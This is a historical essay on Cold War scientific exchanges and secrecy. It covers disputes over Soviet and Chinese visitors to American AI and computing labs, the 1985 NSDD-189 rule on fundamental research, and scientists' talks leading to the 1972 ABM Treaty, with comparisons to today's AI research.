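The Pentagon's 1985 account challenges part of Alexander's argument. According to the Soviet files, more than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited from Western documents and hardware by the early 1980s, and some had saved several years. The Soviet system was evidently better at using foreign technology than Alexander and the six had thought. But most of the technology requests were for hardware, and the Pentagon analysts thought the Soviets were weakest at designing, testing and manufacturing advanced systems, not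 in basic or applied science. University laboratories were therefore mostly offering Moscow scientific knowledge of the kind it already had.

East Germany is a test of whether a planned economy could benefit from foreign secrets. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched East German informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 with the productivity of each industry. Espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, mostly through a small number of high-quality reports, and industries already closest to the West German level gained most. The study covered informants rather than exchange visitors, and it measured industrial productivity rather than military strength. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a planned economy would waste whatever it learned. It also suggests that averages can mislead, because many harmless visits do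 not offset one that gives away something important to people ready to use it.

Alexander expected the risk from exchanges to grow. Weapons were becoming too complex for the military industries to develop alone, and civilian scientists were doing several times as much military work as in the 1960s. Counts based on émigré scientists' accounts suggested that almost half of the Soviet Academy's institutes had done military work. A visitor from a civilian institute was therefore more likely to work for a military customer at home than during the first exchanges.

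### Security by accomplishment

The Corson panel argued that the United States would be safer in the long run staying ahead of its rivals than trying to keep everything secret, an approach it called "security by accomplishment". Scientists work faster when they can talk freely, so restrictions meant to slow a rival would slow Americans as well. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union would learn from open research, but thought American industry and the armed forces could turn new ideas into products quickly enough to stay ahead.

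It wanted no limits on the great majority of university research, and strict classification for the small part that had to be secret. Between these lay a few grey areas, of which the clearest in 1982 was part of microelectronics. The panel would allow restrictions there only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
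2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with controls at least as secure.

Even then, the government could only bar citizens of certain countries from working on research projects it funded and ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript. The visitors could still attend lectures and enter the buildings. Corson explained that the danger came from immersing a visitor in a research programme for a long time, not from a casual look at equipment or data. In its report, the panel likewise named long working relationships and apprenticeships as the most effective way for know-how to leak from the research community. The panel was therefore most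 worried about the kind of visit the exchanges had been set up to provide, although it had found little evidence of damage from the exchanges.

Much of today's AI research would meet the first two conditions, because a new method can reach a product within months and often has military uses. A method is less likely to meet the last two if Chinese laboratories already know it or could find it in a published paper. Unpublished training techniques at a leading company are more likely to meet them, and a researcher there may also spend years working beside the people who developed those techniques.

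The panel also considered China, which had about 6,000 students at American universities in 1982, with the American government's encouragement. The National Academies chapter recommended easing the controls on cooperation with China, partly because China's armed forces were much less able than the Soviet Union's to use advanced technology. That reason no longer holds, because China now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

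## AI researchers and the Cold War, 1975-1982

By the time the Corson panel reported in 1982, AI researchers had spent several years arguing with both governments over who could attend conferences or visit laboratories. AI was still a small academic field, and Americans did most of the research. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford University's AI laboratory, kept letters, drafts and electronic messages about these disputes on the laboratory's computer, and they are franker than most official accounts.

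### A refused scientist at a Soviet conference

In 1973 the organisers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence voted to hold their 1975 meeting in the Soviet Union, which received 8 votes to Japan's 3 and West Germany's 1. According to McCarthy's *Participation of a Would-Be Emigrant in a Scientific Conference* (1975), the Soviet side agreed that Patrick Winston of MIT would control the programme and that scientists from every country could attend, but nobody asked which Soviet scientists could attend.

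The question came up over Alexander Lerner, a Moscow specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. When Lerner tried to emigrate to Israel in 1971, the government refused to let him go, his institute fired him, and a new edition of his book appeared without his name. About a year before the conference, Jack Minker of the University of Maryland asked the organisers to move it because of how the Soviet Union treated dissidents and would-be emigrants. They declined because nothing had changed since their vote. Minker then proposed a panel for the conference and invited Lerner to join it. Winston accepted the panel because the topic was suitable, without regard to Minker's motives.

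In May 1975 the New York Times reported that the KGB had told Lerner he could not go. Minker renewed his campaign and collected about 500 cards of support from AI researchers. The organisers made their threat privately. On 27 July Clowes, Earnest and colleagues (1975), a group of eight that included McCarthy and Marvin Minsky of MIT, wrote to the Soviet Council for Cybernetics. They said they still planned to come and had urged others to do so, but that there would be "a public protest at the Conference" if Lerner could not take part. They added that they had not publicised this warning, so Moscow could give way without appearing to. They planned to play a tape of Lerner's talk but had not decided what else the protest would involve.

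When the foreign organisers reached Moscow, their Soviet counterparts were still arguing that no Soviet organisation had nominated Lerner to the national delegation. The foreign organisers answered that people came to this conference as individuals. On the opening morning in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, the local host, a cyberneticist named Chavchanidze, offered a compromise. Lerner could take part as a guest, outside the Soviet delegation, if he and the foreign organisers promised to discourage political activity. They agreed, and the panel met in a crowded room without incident. McCarthy wrote that no scientist in Lerner's position had taken part in a Soviet scientific meeting before.

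*AI & State Security* (1975), an item in the Soviet dissidents' underground bulletin *Chronicle of Current Events*, names three more refused scientists. One was O. Ya. Gelman, whom Chavchanidze's own institute had dismissed after he applied to emigrate. About a month before the conference, the authorities suddenly gave Gelman an exit visa and told him to leave at once, so he missed the meeting.

The other two were brothers from Tbilisi, Isai and Grigory Goldstein. They came to Lerner's panel, where one introduced himself as being from Israel. The KGB picked them up the next day and, according to McCarthy, made them promise under threat of arrest to stay away unless they had a proper invitation. Chavchanidze said they could come as far as he was concerned. They attended on the last morning, and the KGB picked them up again and told them they could not return, whatever anyone said. Some participants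 wanted to hold a session at the brothers' home, but the organisers refused because their bargain covered only Lerner.

The two accounts disagree about why the Soviet side changed its position. In the dissidents' version, the organisers polled their members, 200 of the 300 who replied wanted to move the conference or stay away if Moscow kept the invited scientists out, and Moscow then admitted Lerner. In McCarthy's version, Minker did the polling and the organisers resisted him. McCarthy is more reliable on this point, because he was one of the organisers and their July letter confirms that most of them opposed a move. The dissidents also ended the Goldsteins' story too early, with Chavchanidze announcing that the Soviet academies had invited them. But they recorded details McCarthy left out, such as KGB officers wearing conference badges without name tags.

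McCarthy tentatively concluded that the organisers had succeeded because they were united in their willingness to protest and in their wish to avoid any incident if Lerner got in. He never learned who had made the Soviet decision. Minker's louder campaign may have helped by making the organisers look moderate. The Soviet embassy had also embarrassed the hosts by refusing a visa to an Israeli scientist, despite the 1973 promise. Still, the result fits the pattern in the young scholars' exchange, where pressure mostly won small concessions.

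McCarthy also noticed that no Soviet colleague objected to Lerner personally, but as far as he knew, none had helped Lerner unprompted. He thought they found it easier to recommend a concession to foreigners than to say they agreed with them. If he was right, foreign scientists can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by giving insiders a safe reason to propose what they already favour.

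The organisers were defending open conferences, and AI safety was not on the agenda. No title in IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1975) refers to dangers from AI. The exchange of papers was also uneven. The hosts had promised translations in time for the printed volume, but the contents list marks 17 papers "NA", apparently meaning not available, and 13 of these had Soviet authors.

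### An export licence for a conference

The American government kept scientists out of conferences too. In early 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American Vacuum Society was preparing the first international conference on bubble memory, which stores computer data in tiny magnetised spots. The Commerce Department required an export licence for the meeting, and the organisers withdrew their invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists, according to Physics Today's *How will revisions to export regulations affect research?* Chinese participants had to sign promises not to reveal what they learned, according to the Christian Science Monitor's January 1982 editorial *Restriction of scholarly freedom on university campuses*. Around the same time as the conference, the State Department refused visas to Soviet scientists who planned to attend a meeting on lasers and fusion.

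Excluding the Soviet scientists could delay them and prevent them from questioning the speakers, but the conference was open, so the results could still reach Moscow through anyone else who attended. George Brown, a congressman from California, asked how the rules could work when a Frenchman could talk to a Chinese scientist at a conference but an American could talk to neither.

Officials treated telling a foreigner something as a form of export. John Vossen, a past president of the society, told Physics Today in 1981 that proposed changes to the arms export rules were "dangerous to the future of technical meetings". By then officials were also applying the idea to university laboratories, and in February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, MIT, Cornell, Caltech and the University of California protested to three cabinet secretaries.

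### No source code for a visitor to Minnesota

On 30 September 1981 Keith Powell, a State Department exchanges officer, wrote to W. R. Franta, a computer science professor at the University of Minnesota. Franta's department was host to Qi Yulu, a visiting scholar from China. National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprints the correspondence. Powell wrote that government reviewers were worried about losing software technology with military uses, and he suggested limits on what Qi could see. The university's president, C. Peter Magrath, answered him on 16 October:

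| Powell's request | Magrath's answer |
|---|---|
| No access to unpublished or classified government-funded work | The university accepts no classified research, but it has unpublished government-funded research all over the campus |
| Mainly course work, with "minimal involvement in applied research" | He did not know what "minimal" meant or how to define applied research |
| Notice before Qi visits any industrial or research facility | The university would have to confine Qi to the student union or contact the department several times a day |
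| No source code and no design data for computer hardware; only published software for parts of operating systems | No specific answer |

Magrath also complained that he did not know who had reviewed Qi's programme or by what standards. He had a recent reason to distrust the department. It had sent plant samples through a third party to a Minnesota laboratory without telling the scientist there where they came from, then used the results to accuse the Soviet Union of biological warfare. The press then attacked the scientist for doing secret weapons research.

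Powell replied in November that Magrath had misunderstood him. He had failed to reach Franta by telephone and had written mainly to get him to call, so they could work out whether export law applied to Qi's studies. The law exempted public information and treated nationalities differently, so a Chinese student might need a licence when a Canadian in the same programme did not. The department asked about the studies of every Chinese scholar and was usually satisfied with the answer. Powell said he had since rewritten his standard letter.

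Magrath did not change his position. On 7 December he wrote that nobody at the university had a duty to report Qi's travels, and that it was not appropriate for professors "to report on or control the activities of our students". He also wrote that federal and state privacy laws protected Qi's records, and that the export laws were too ambiguous to override the privacy laws without a specific legal reason. He asked Powell to send any further questions in writing, with a copy to him.

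Magrath was right that most of the requests were too vague to follow. But a computer science department can identify source code and could have withheld particular programs, and Magrath never explained why it should not. Powell had proposed limits before establishing that any law required them. Neither man discussed what Qi was likely to learn or whether Chinese computer scientists already knew it.

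The State Department cleared the Soviet scientist Mikhail Gololobov to visit MIT on condition that he not see its work on nutrition and food supplements, because of concerns about genetic engineering. MIT's provost, Francis Low, told the president of the National Academy of Sciences on 19 January 1982 that the university could neither accept nor enforce these terms. On the same day, the Academy stopped sending universities letters about such restrictions.

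### Nikolay Umnov and the walking robots

One of those letters concerned Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist coming for three months under the interacademy programme. Bernard Roth, a professor of mechanical engineering, was to be his host at Stanford. Associated Press' *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982) reports that Umnov could study the mechanical theory of how robots walk, but could not visit companies, learn about control units or programming techniques, or see anything not already in the open literature.

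Stanford refused, and its vice-provost, Gerald Lieberman, wrote that the campus was "completely open" and that policing visitors would disrupt creative research. Two hosts at the University of Wisconsin then said they would withdraw as well. Umnov was to spend six weeks at Ohio State, where Robert McGhee was willing to accept restrictions only for a visit of two or three days.

In February the State Department revised its terms, according to Senger's *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist*, a Harvard Crimson report. Umnov could now see research "intended to result in openly available documents" or meant for lectures and seminars, though he still could not visit companies. Lieberman accepted, and said Stanford would treat Umnov like any other foreign visitor. This was a large concession, because the January terms would have limited Umnov to work already in print, while the February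 terms covered anything that researchers intended to publish, which at Stanford was nearly everything.

But Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, reported that the State Department had "seemingly relented" and then refused to issue Umnov a visa. The article gives no reason. A Commerce Department official, Bohdan Denysyk, had already named visa restrictions as one alternative to export controls for keeping foreign scholars away from critical information. The government can deny a visa even if universities refuse to police their visitors.

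### Roth's case for openness and McCarthy's for compromise

Roth called the restrictions "absurd". He told the Associated Press that Americans who knew about robotics had learned from the Russians, that its military uses were very small, and that Soviet scientists already knew or could easily work out everything Stanford was doing in the field. If the last claim was correct, the visit would have done no harm by the counterfactual test.

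McCarthy replied in an electronic discussion with colleagues the next day. He thought Roth and Lieberman had misstated facts to strengthen their case. He wrote that robotics did have military uses and that Soviet researchers were mostly behind, having done substantial work only on walking machines.

But walking machines were Umnov's field. The Tbilisi proceedings contain at least three Soviet papers on them, so American specialists could well have learned something from him. Another participant in the discussion suggested that, if so, someone should tell the State Department it was restricting imports rather than exports. Roth was probably right about the mechanics of walking, and McCarthy about control and programming. The January terms made roughly the same division, so the reviewers seem to have understood the subject, but they were wrong to add the ban on all unpublished work.

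McCarthy also called it "phoney" to say that Stanford could not restrict a visitor. The university's own office for foreign visitors made their schedules, so it could leave out a few military projects and tell the people running them that it had done so. Stanford was also already planning to give special access to the 12 companies that were paying for its new Center for Integrated Systems. That plan weakens Lieberman's claim that the campus was completely open, although favouring a sponsor is easier than keeping a guest away from his host's daily work. McCarthy admitted that his method would not stop someone from telling everything in the coffee shop, but he thought it would probably satisfy the State Department and achieve most of what it wanted.

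*Faculty Statement on Soviet Visitors* (1982), an unsigned draft from March in McCarthy's files, makes a more careful case for compromise. It starts from the fact that Stanford eventually published almost everything important it did, except perhaps some skills. But between a discovery and its publication, a university could limit what the Soviet Union learned without classifying anything, if people were careful about what they said and who received their unpublished reports. The opening notes for the statement's first version put the aim more bluntly, as "delaying Soviet access to areas in which we are ahead".

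This is a good answer to hosts who argued that their work was published anyway, but a delay protects very little in a subject where the rival is level or ahead. The draft contains no estimate of the usual delay or its value. The February terms had removed this protection anyway, since they let Umnov see work before publication.

McCarthy also complained that the exchanges were not reciprocal. Soviet law barred scientists from giving foreigners unpublished scientific information in writing, which was the main reason his attempt to collaborate by letter with the computer scientist Andrei Ershov had broken down. In 1965, people from a secret Moscow institute had talked to him while pretending to work somewhere else. He found that American scientists enjoyed these visits and did not much mind if the exchange was uneven. It was good for the ego to explain things, he wrote, and "Only later do I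 notice that I have learned almost nothing."

This is one man's memory, but it agrees with the Kaysen panel's admission that Americans had probably taught more than they learned. It also helps explain why hosts were poor judges of whether a visit was worthwhile. McCarthy thought the State Department often bargained better. In the 1960s it closed Pittsburgh to Soviet visitors until Americans could see Novosibirsk, a closed city with a large scientific centre. Americans were the first foreigners to get in.

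In 1982 McCarthy wanted Stanford to bargain as he had over Tbilisi in 1975, when he threatened a protest and then accepted limits on political activity so that Lerner could attend. According to the March draft, complete refusal might lead Congress to legislate restrictions, or lead the government and industry to move their research elsewhere. But Stanford's refusal won better terms within weeks, and it is hard to know whether compromise would have saved the visit. McCarthy guessed that the Defense Department had opposed the visit from the start.

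### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

On 21 September 1985 the Reagan administration settled part of this argument with a directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes company research, product development and manufacturing, because their results usually stay private.

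For federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the rule works like this:

1. Before awarding money, the agency decides whether the work needs to be secret.
2. If it does, the agency classifies it and handles it under the normal rules for secrets.
3. If it does not, the government may not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".
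4. The agency reviews its grants and contracts from time to time in case the answer has changed.

The directive cites the Corson panel's finding that universities were only a minor source of lost technology. Like the February terms for Umnov, it also distinguishes research by whether the researchers meant to publish it.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exception in the third step a loophole. A memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information under existing laws. Powell had cited two such laws, the export control acts, in his dispute with Magrath. Under the new rule he could no longer have asked Minnesota to keep Qi away from all unpublished government-funded work merely as a precaution, but he could still have argued that an export law covered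 particular source code. The directive would not have helped Umnov, because it covers research and has no rule about visas.

The rule still holds. COGR, an association of American research universities, reported in September 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed it in guidance issued that August. Officials are to presume that basic research and applied research on a university campus are fundamental, and to avoid publication reviews and export controls unless a law or regulation requires them. Their security reviews should generally exclude students and junior staff.

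Since then the government has tightened control over whom researchers work with. One reason is a congressional report, which COGR summarised, that counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 with both Defense Department funding and Chinese collaborators. More than 700 involved organisations tied to China's military research and industry, though COGR noted concerns about the accuracy of the data. In 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered 30 universities and other academic institutions to audit their ties to listed foreign organisations by 31 August and end problematic partnerships, or risk losing future federal research money. In July the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with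 flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) added plans for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects.

*Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a White House budget office proposal due to take effect in December 2026. Since 2011, scientists have not been able to use NASA money for bilateral projects with China, and the proposal would in effect extend that ban to all federal research money. An American scientist could still publish an unclassified result for anyone in China to read, but could not use a federal grant to work on it with a colleague there.

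## Scientists' talks on missile defence and arms control

Supporters of contact between rival scientists often point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defence against each other's nuclear missiles. In the usual account, American scientists worked out why such defences were dangerous and convinced Soviet colleagues at private meetings, and those colleagues then convinced their leaders. If this is true, a safety norm passed between two hostile governments and limited what both built. The talks also carried little risk of leaking capabilities, because participants discussed what the weapons were for and how many each side needed, and said little about how to make them.

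### Why a defence could be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming nuclear missile in flight. Many American scientists were worried about this seemingly harmless weapon, and a small example shows why. Suppose countries A and B have 200 missiles each. A surprise attack by A would destroy 150 of B's missiles on the ground, but A's government would never risk having the other 50 land on its own cities.

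| Situation | B's missiles left after A attacks | A's interceptors | Missiles that land on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has defences | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A builds 60 interceptors, each able to stop one missile | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| B responds with 60 more missiles | 110 | 60 | 50 |

A would not dare to attack without defences, but it might with 60 interceptors. They would be little use if B fired first, because 140 of B's 200 missiles would still get through. If both countries have interceptors, each does much better by striking first, so a crisis could lead to a war that neither government wanted.

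The last row shows how an arms race begins. B's extra missiles put A back where it started, and both countries have spent a lot of money. B may well build more than 60, because it can't test A's interceptors and has to allow for A adding more. If B builds 120 and the interceptors then fail, a full attack would hit A with 320 missiles instead of 200. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, made a similar argument to President Lyndon Johnson in January 1967. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), he said that defences on both sides would lead to more deaths in a nuclear war, because each side tends to overbuild in response.

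The argument is weaker when missiles are hidden in submarines, because they are hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so give neither side much reason to fire first. It is also weaker when new missiles cost more than the interceptors that stop them, because a country then cannot afford to outbuild the defence.

### The first contacts, 1957-1964

Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first Pugwash conference in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear weapons. The Soviet government chose and monitored its delegates, and it hoped to use the meetings for propaganda.

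It also sent senior people. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found Pugwash, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994) that a vice-president of the Soviet Academy led the first Soviet delegation. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who later headed the delegation, was also a vice-president and had been deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the main Soviet nuclear research centre.

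*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study for people considering whether to fund similar talks, found good evidence that one important participant changed his mind. In January 1964 Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic to it, according to two Americans who had met him before and after. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, then helped persuade their government.

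American officials were making the same case. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), Foster said both countries could do without a major ABM system, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviet Union had already begun to build such a system around Moscow. Soviet leaders could therefore have heard the argument from their ambassador as early as from their scientists.

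### Kosygin's refusal in 1967

In February 1967 the British foreign secretary, George Brown, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London that ABM systems would hinder arms reductions, according to a British record published by the National Security Archive. In June Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch on the 23rd the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Kosygin to limit both offensive and defensive missiles.

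Kosygin blamed world tension much more on the growth of offensive weapons than on defences, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. He was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and called this a commercial approach. Two days later he refused to discuss defences alone. Johnson replied that he had meant both kinds of weapon, but Kosygin still saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East was unsettled, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

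The Soviet government changed its position on missile defences after this meeting, though by less than the word "refusal" suggests. People who credit the scientists with the change sometimes measure it from this meeting, but Kosygin had offered to agree with McNamara if the talks covered offensive as well as defensive weapons. He largely got those terms in May 1972, when the two governments signed the ABM Treaty together with an agreement on offensive missiles. In the treaty, the Soviet government accepted a limit of two ABM sites for each country, later cut to one.

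Some of the five-year delay had causes other than missile defence. The US Department of State records that Soviet leaders put off talks because of Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia just before the talks were due to be announced.

### The study group in Moscow

A smaller group that grew out of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, did much of the detailed arguing. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired its American side. The group was unofficial, but both governments knew what it was doing. Doty (1967) told McNamara in a letter that October that his group had always kept Washington informed, and that he understood Kosygin had approved private technical talks. He admitted he could not be sure how closely his Soviet contacts were connected to decision-makers.

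The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The confidential record, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, lists Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, among the Americans. The Soviet participants included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. Several other people sat in the back row without taking part. Rani, following earlier research, says Soviet officials attended.

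Millionshchikov announced that the Soviet side accepted the American agenda, then read out a substantially different one. His version included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them "thin", so a Soviet delegation was ready to discuss limits on defences six months after Glassboro.

The Americans' case against missile defence was awkward to make because Johnson's government had just decided to build a limited ABM system of its own, aimed mainly at China. Wiesner had told Johnson in January that the United States did not need one for that purpose, but the scientists had failed to persuade him. Jack Ruina of MIT explained that Soviet missile defences had made it hard for American opponents of ABM to win the argument. He added that the United States was also developing missiles with several warheads each, partly to get past Soviet defences.

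A. N. Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether the Americans meant that defences had caused the new warheads, and said that if so, he disagreed. George Rathjens of MIT said they did mean that, but that the United States might be overreacting. Wiesner suggested that each country could keep as few as one or two hundred missiles, but said an ABM system would be extremely unsettling at that level. He thought a defence might be useful only if both sides gave up all their missiles and wanted protection against a few that someone had hidden.

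The Soviets also influenced the Americans. V. M. Khvostov, a Soviet participant, was pleased that the Americans now discussed offence and defence together, which he said was very different from what he had heard at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner agreed with the Soviets that the two belonged together, and said that at Udaipur the Americans had only begun to assess what ABM systems would do. The argument the Americans brought to Moscow was therefore better than their original one, partly because it now treated offence and defence together, as the Soviets had long demanded. But McNamara had made the same change at Glassboro, so the scientists were not the only people who could present this argument to the Soviets.

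The record also makes it less likely that years of steady contact wore down Soviet doubts. Doty opened by regretting that the two groups had not stayed in close touch for the previous three years. Kapitsa called the Vietnam War a great gulf between them, and Millionshchikov said that all the Soviet participants agreed. Personal relations survived this. Time reported that at a later Pugwash conference in Sochi, Millionshchikov lunged after a Frisbee thrown by a Columbia University specialist on Russia.

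Two people at the Moscow meeting later worked on the treaty, Kissinger in Nixon's White House and Shchukin in the Soviet delegation to the arms talks. The meeting had given both some practice with the other side's arguments, though it may not have changed their minds.

### Did the scientists bring about the treaty?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist who studied how peace movements and scientists affected Soviet policy, makes the fullest case that the talks influenced it. In Rani's account, much of his argument concerns the scientists' connections to Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of a Soviet commission on arms control. The leaders also noticed what happened at the conferences, including a 1967 dispute between a leading Soviet scientist who wanted to limit ABM systems and a Soviet military official who did not. The Soviet government later said, both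 in public and in private talks with the Americans, that defences could be destabilising.

This shows that the scientists could have influenced the decision. But Rani found very little evidence that any of them put the case directly to a leader, and Soviet officials may have borrowed American language because it helped them negotiate. Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash also came to oppose missile defences after reading American arguments or thinking about the problem themselves.

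A 1983 letter from Soviet scientists seems to support Evangelista. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, published in Physics Today, reports that the letter credited American physicists with helping to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would stimulate an arms race. But the Soviet scientists had a reason to be generous, because President Reagan had just announced a large new missile defence programme and they wanted the letter's American recipients as allies against it. The letter also credits the Americans with persuading physicists, which is easier to believe than that they persuaded the Soviet government.

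Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives more of the credit to American politics. In his account, a group of American experts developed the theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Adler and Evangelista agree that the ideas came from America and mattered. But if the American government had already adopted them, its negotiators could have taken them to Moscow without Pugwash.

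There are also explanations that barely need the scientists' ideas:

- **Cost:** Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful projects. But a government that only wants to save money can build less without a treaty. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American briefing for NATO, suggested that Moscow might save money by building slowly or limiting the system. A treaty adds the assurance that the other side will not build either.
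- **Technical failure:** by the time of the negotiations, Soviet leaders may have decided that no ABM system would work well enough to matter. In that case they gave up very little. This explanation is not entirely separate from the scientists' influence, because the Americans had also argued that defences would fail.
- **The American programme as a bargaining counter:** in early 1967 only the Soviet Union was building a system. By 1972 the United States had one to trade, and Soviet leaders may have signed mainly to stop it. This explains the timing better than the scientists' argument does, since Soviet scientists had heard that argument in 1964.

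The American government had its own reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. Nixon's officials valued it because it could check the Soviet missile threat, according to Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001). *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. People could therefore support the treaty even if they disagreed about why it was good.

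Rani thought it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and would have agreed anyway, or that they still had hopes for it and needed the scientists' argument. She nevertheless called the case a "big win" for track two dialogue. When readers questioned her, she said a treaty without Pugwash's influence was possible but quite unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with even odds. She also chose Pugwash because it looked promising, so the case suggests what such talks can achieve at their best, but funders can learn little from it about what an ordinary dialogue is likely to do.

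The scientists probably changed the minds of several senior Soviet experts and made the treaty easier for Soviet leaders to understand. Whether those leaders would have refused without them is unknown. Soviet records from about 1967 to 1971 could settle much of it:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The scientists' argument | Millionshchikov or Artsimovich reported to the leaders, who then used the argument in private when deciding their position |
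| Cost | Budget papers gave savings as a main reason for limits |
| Technical failure | Test reports or expert reviews wrote off the Moscow system before the leaders chose limits |
| The American programme | Instructions to negotiators put stopping the American system first |

Papers of this kind survive for earlier years. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cites files from the Communist Party's Central Committee on Pugwash between 1957 and 1960, including the Soviet Academy's request to send a delegation to Geneva. Garwin, an American physicist who took part in the study group, described a later Central Committee review of missile defence technology, around 1980, that rejected interceptors in orbit as too costly and vulnerable. A similar review from about 1970 would be the most useful document, especially if it named the committee's advisers.

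Even if the scientists were decisive in bringing about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it did less than its reputation suggests. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had been about to build a defence against a full attack. The treaty's larger benefit was probably that it made later arms talks easier.

### The academies' own committees

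After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, leading members of both academies became more worried about nuclear war. Specialists from the two academies met in June 1981 to plan regular talks. The academies' parallel Committees on International Security and Arms Control first met in January 1982 and had met 30 times by 2004, according to the National Research Council. The meetings were closed and covered scientific and technical subjects.

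The National Research Council thought the talks were important because the members were experts, the academies kept funding them and both governments wanted to hear the results. These reasons show that people valued the committees, but not that the committees changed any particular decision. The evidence of influence is stronger for the wider group of Soviet academics. Under Gorbachev, some joined government delegations at disarmament talks in Geneva, and some of the scientists who advised him also took part in the interacademy programme, according to the Council.

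Evangelista concluded that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in the 1980s on both missile defence and nuclear testing. Scientists also worked on monitoring nuclear tests. He found that after 1989 the community's members were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. A scientist in a highly centralised state may find it very hard to get a hearing, but needs to convince only a few people.

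### What the Sakharov suspension achieved

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, a nuclear physicist and leading dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. He was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the next month its council suspended joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects for six months. The suspension immediately affected plans in physics, science policy and experimental psychology, and discouraged new proposals. The council kept extending it until 1985.

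The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, so those visits continued. It also exempted the planned talks on security and arms control, which it considered too important to stop. These exceptions protected the most valuable contacts, but they also let the Soviet Academy keep much of what it wanted from the relationship while Sakharov stayed in Gorky.

By 1985 the council had concluded that its contacts with the Soviet Academy had become too weak to help persecuted scientists. After considerable argument it restored the full programme, although Sakharov was still in exile. Relations between the governments were also improving, and the American academy had money for new work. The MacArthur Foundation had given it $3 million in 1984 for a ten-year programme with the Soviet Union and China, according to the National Research Council.

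The Soviet Academy was eager to resume the work, provided it kept to science and avoided human rights. The 1986 agreement got round this condition with a clause about "the environment affecting cooperation", which both sides understood to refer to human rights. The Soviet Academy then began to answer questions about particular scientists, though its answers were usually discouraging. It would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the scientists on the American lists. It also said many of the others could not leave because they had once known state secrets.

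The suspension showed support for Sakharov, but there is no sign that it shortened his exile. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986, more than a year after the Americans had lifted the suspension. Pressure on the Soviet Academy had little chance of working because the Academy had not ordered the exile and could not end it. In the disputes over exchange students, too, the people under pressure could not grant the demand.

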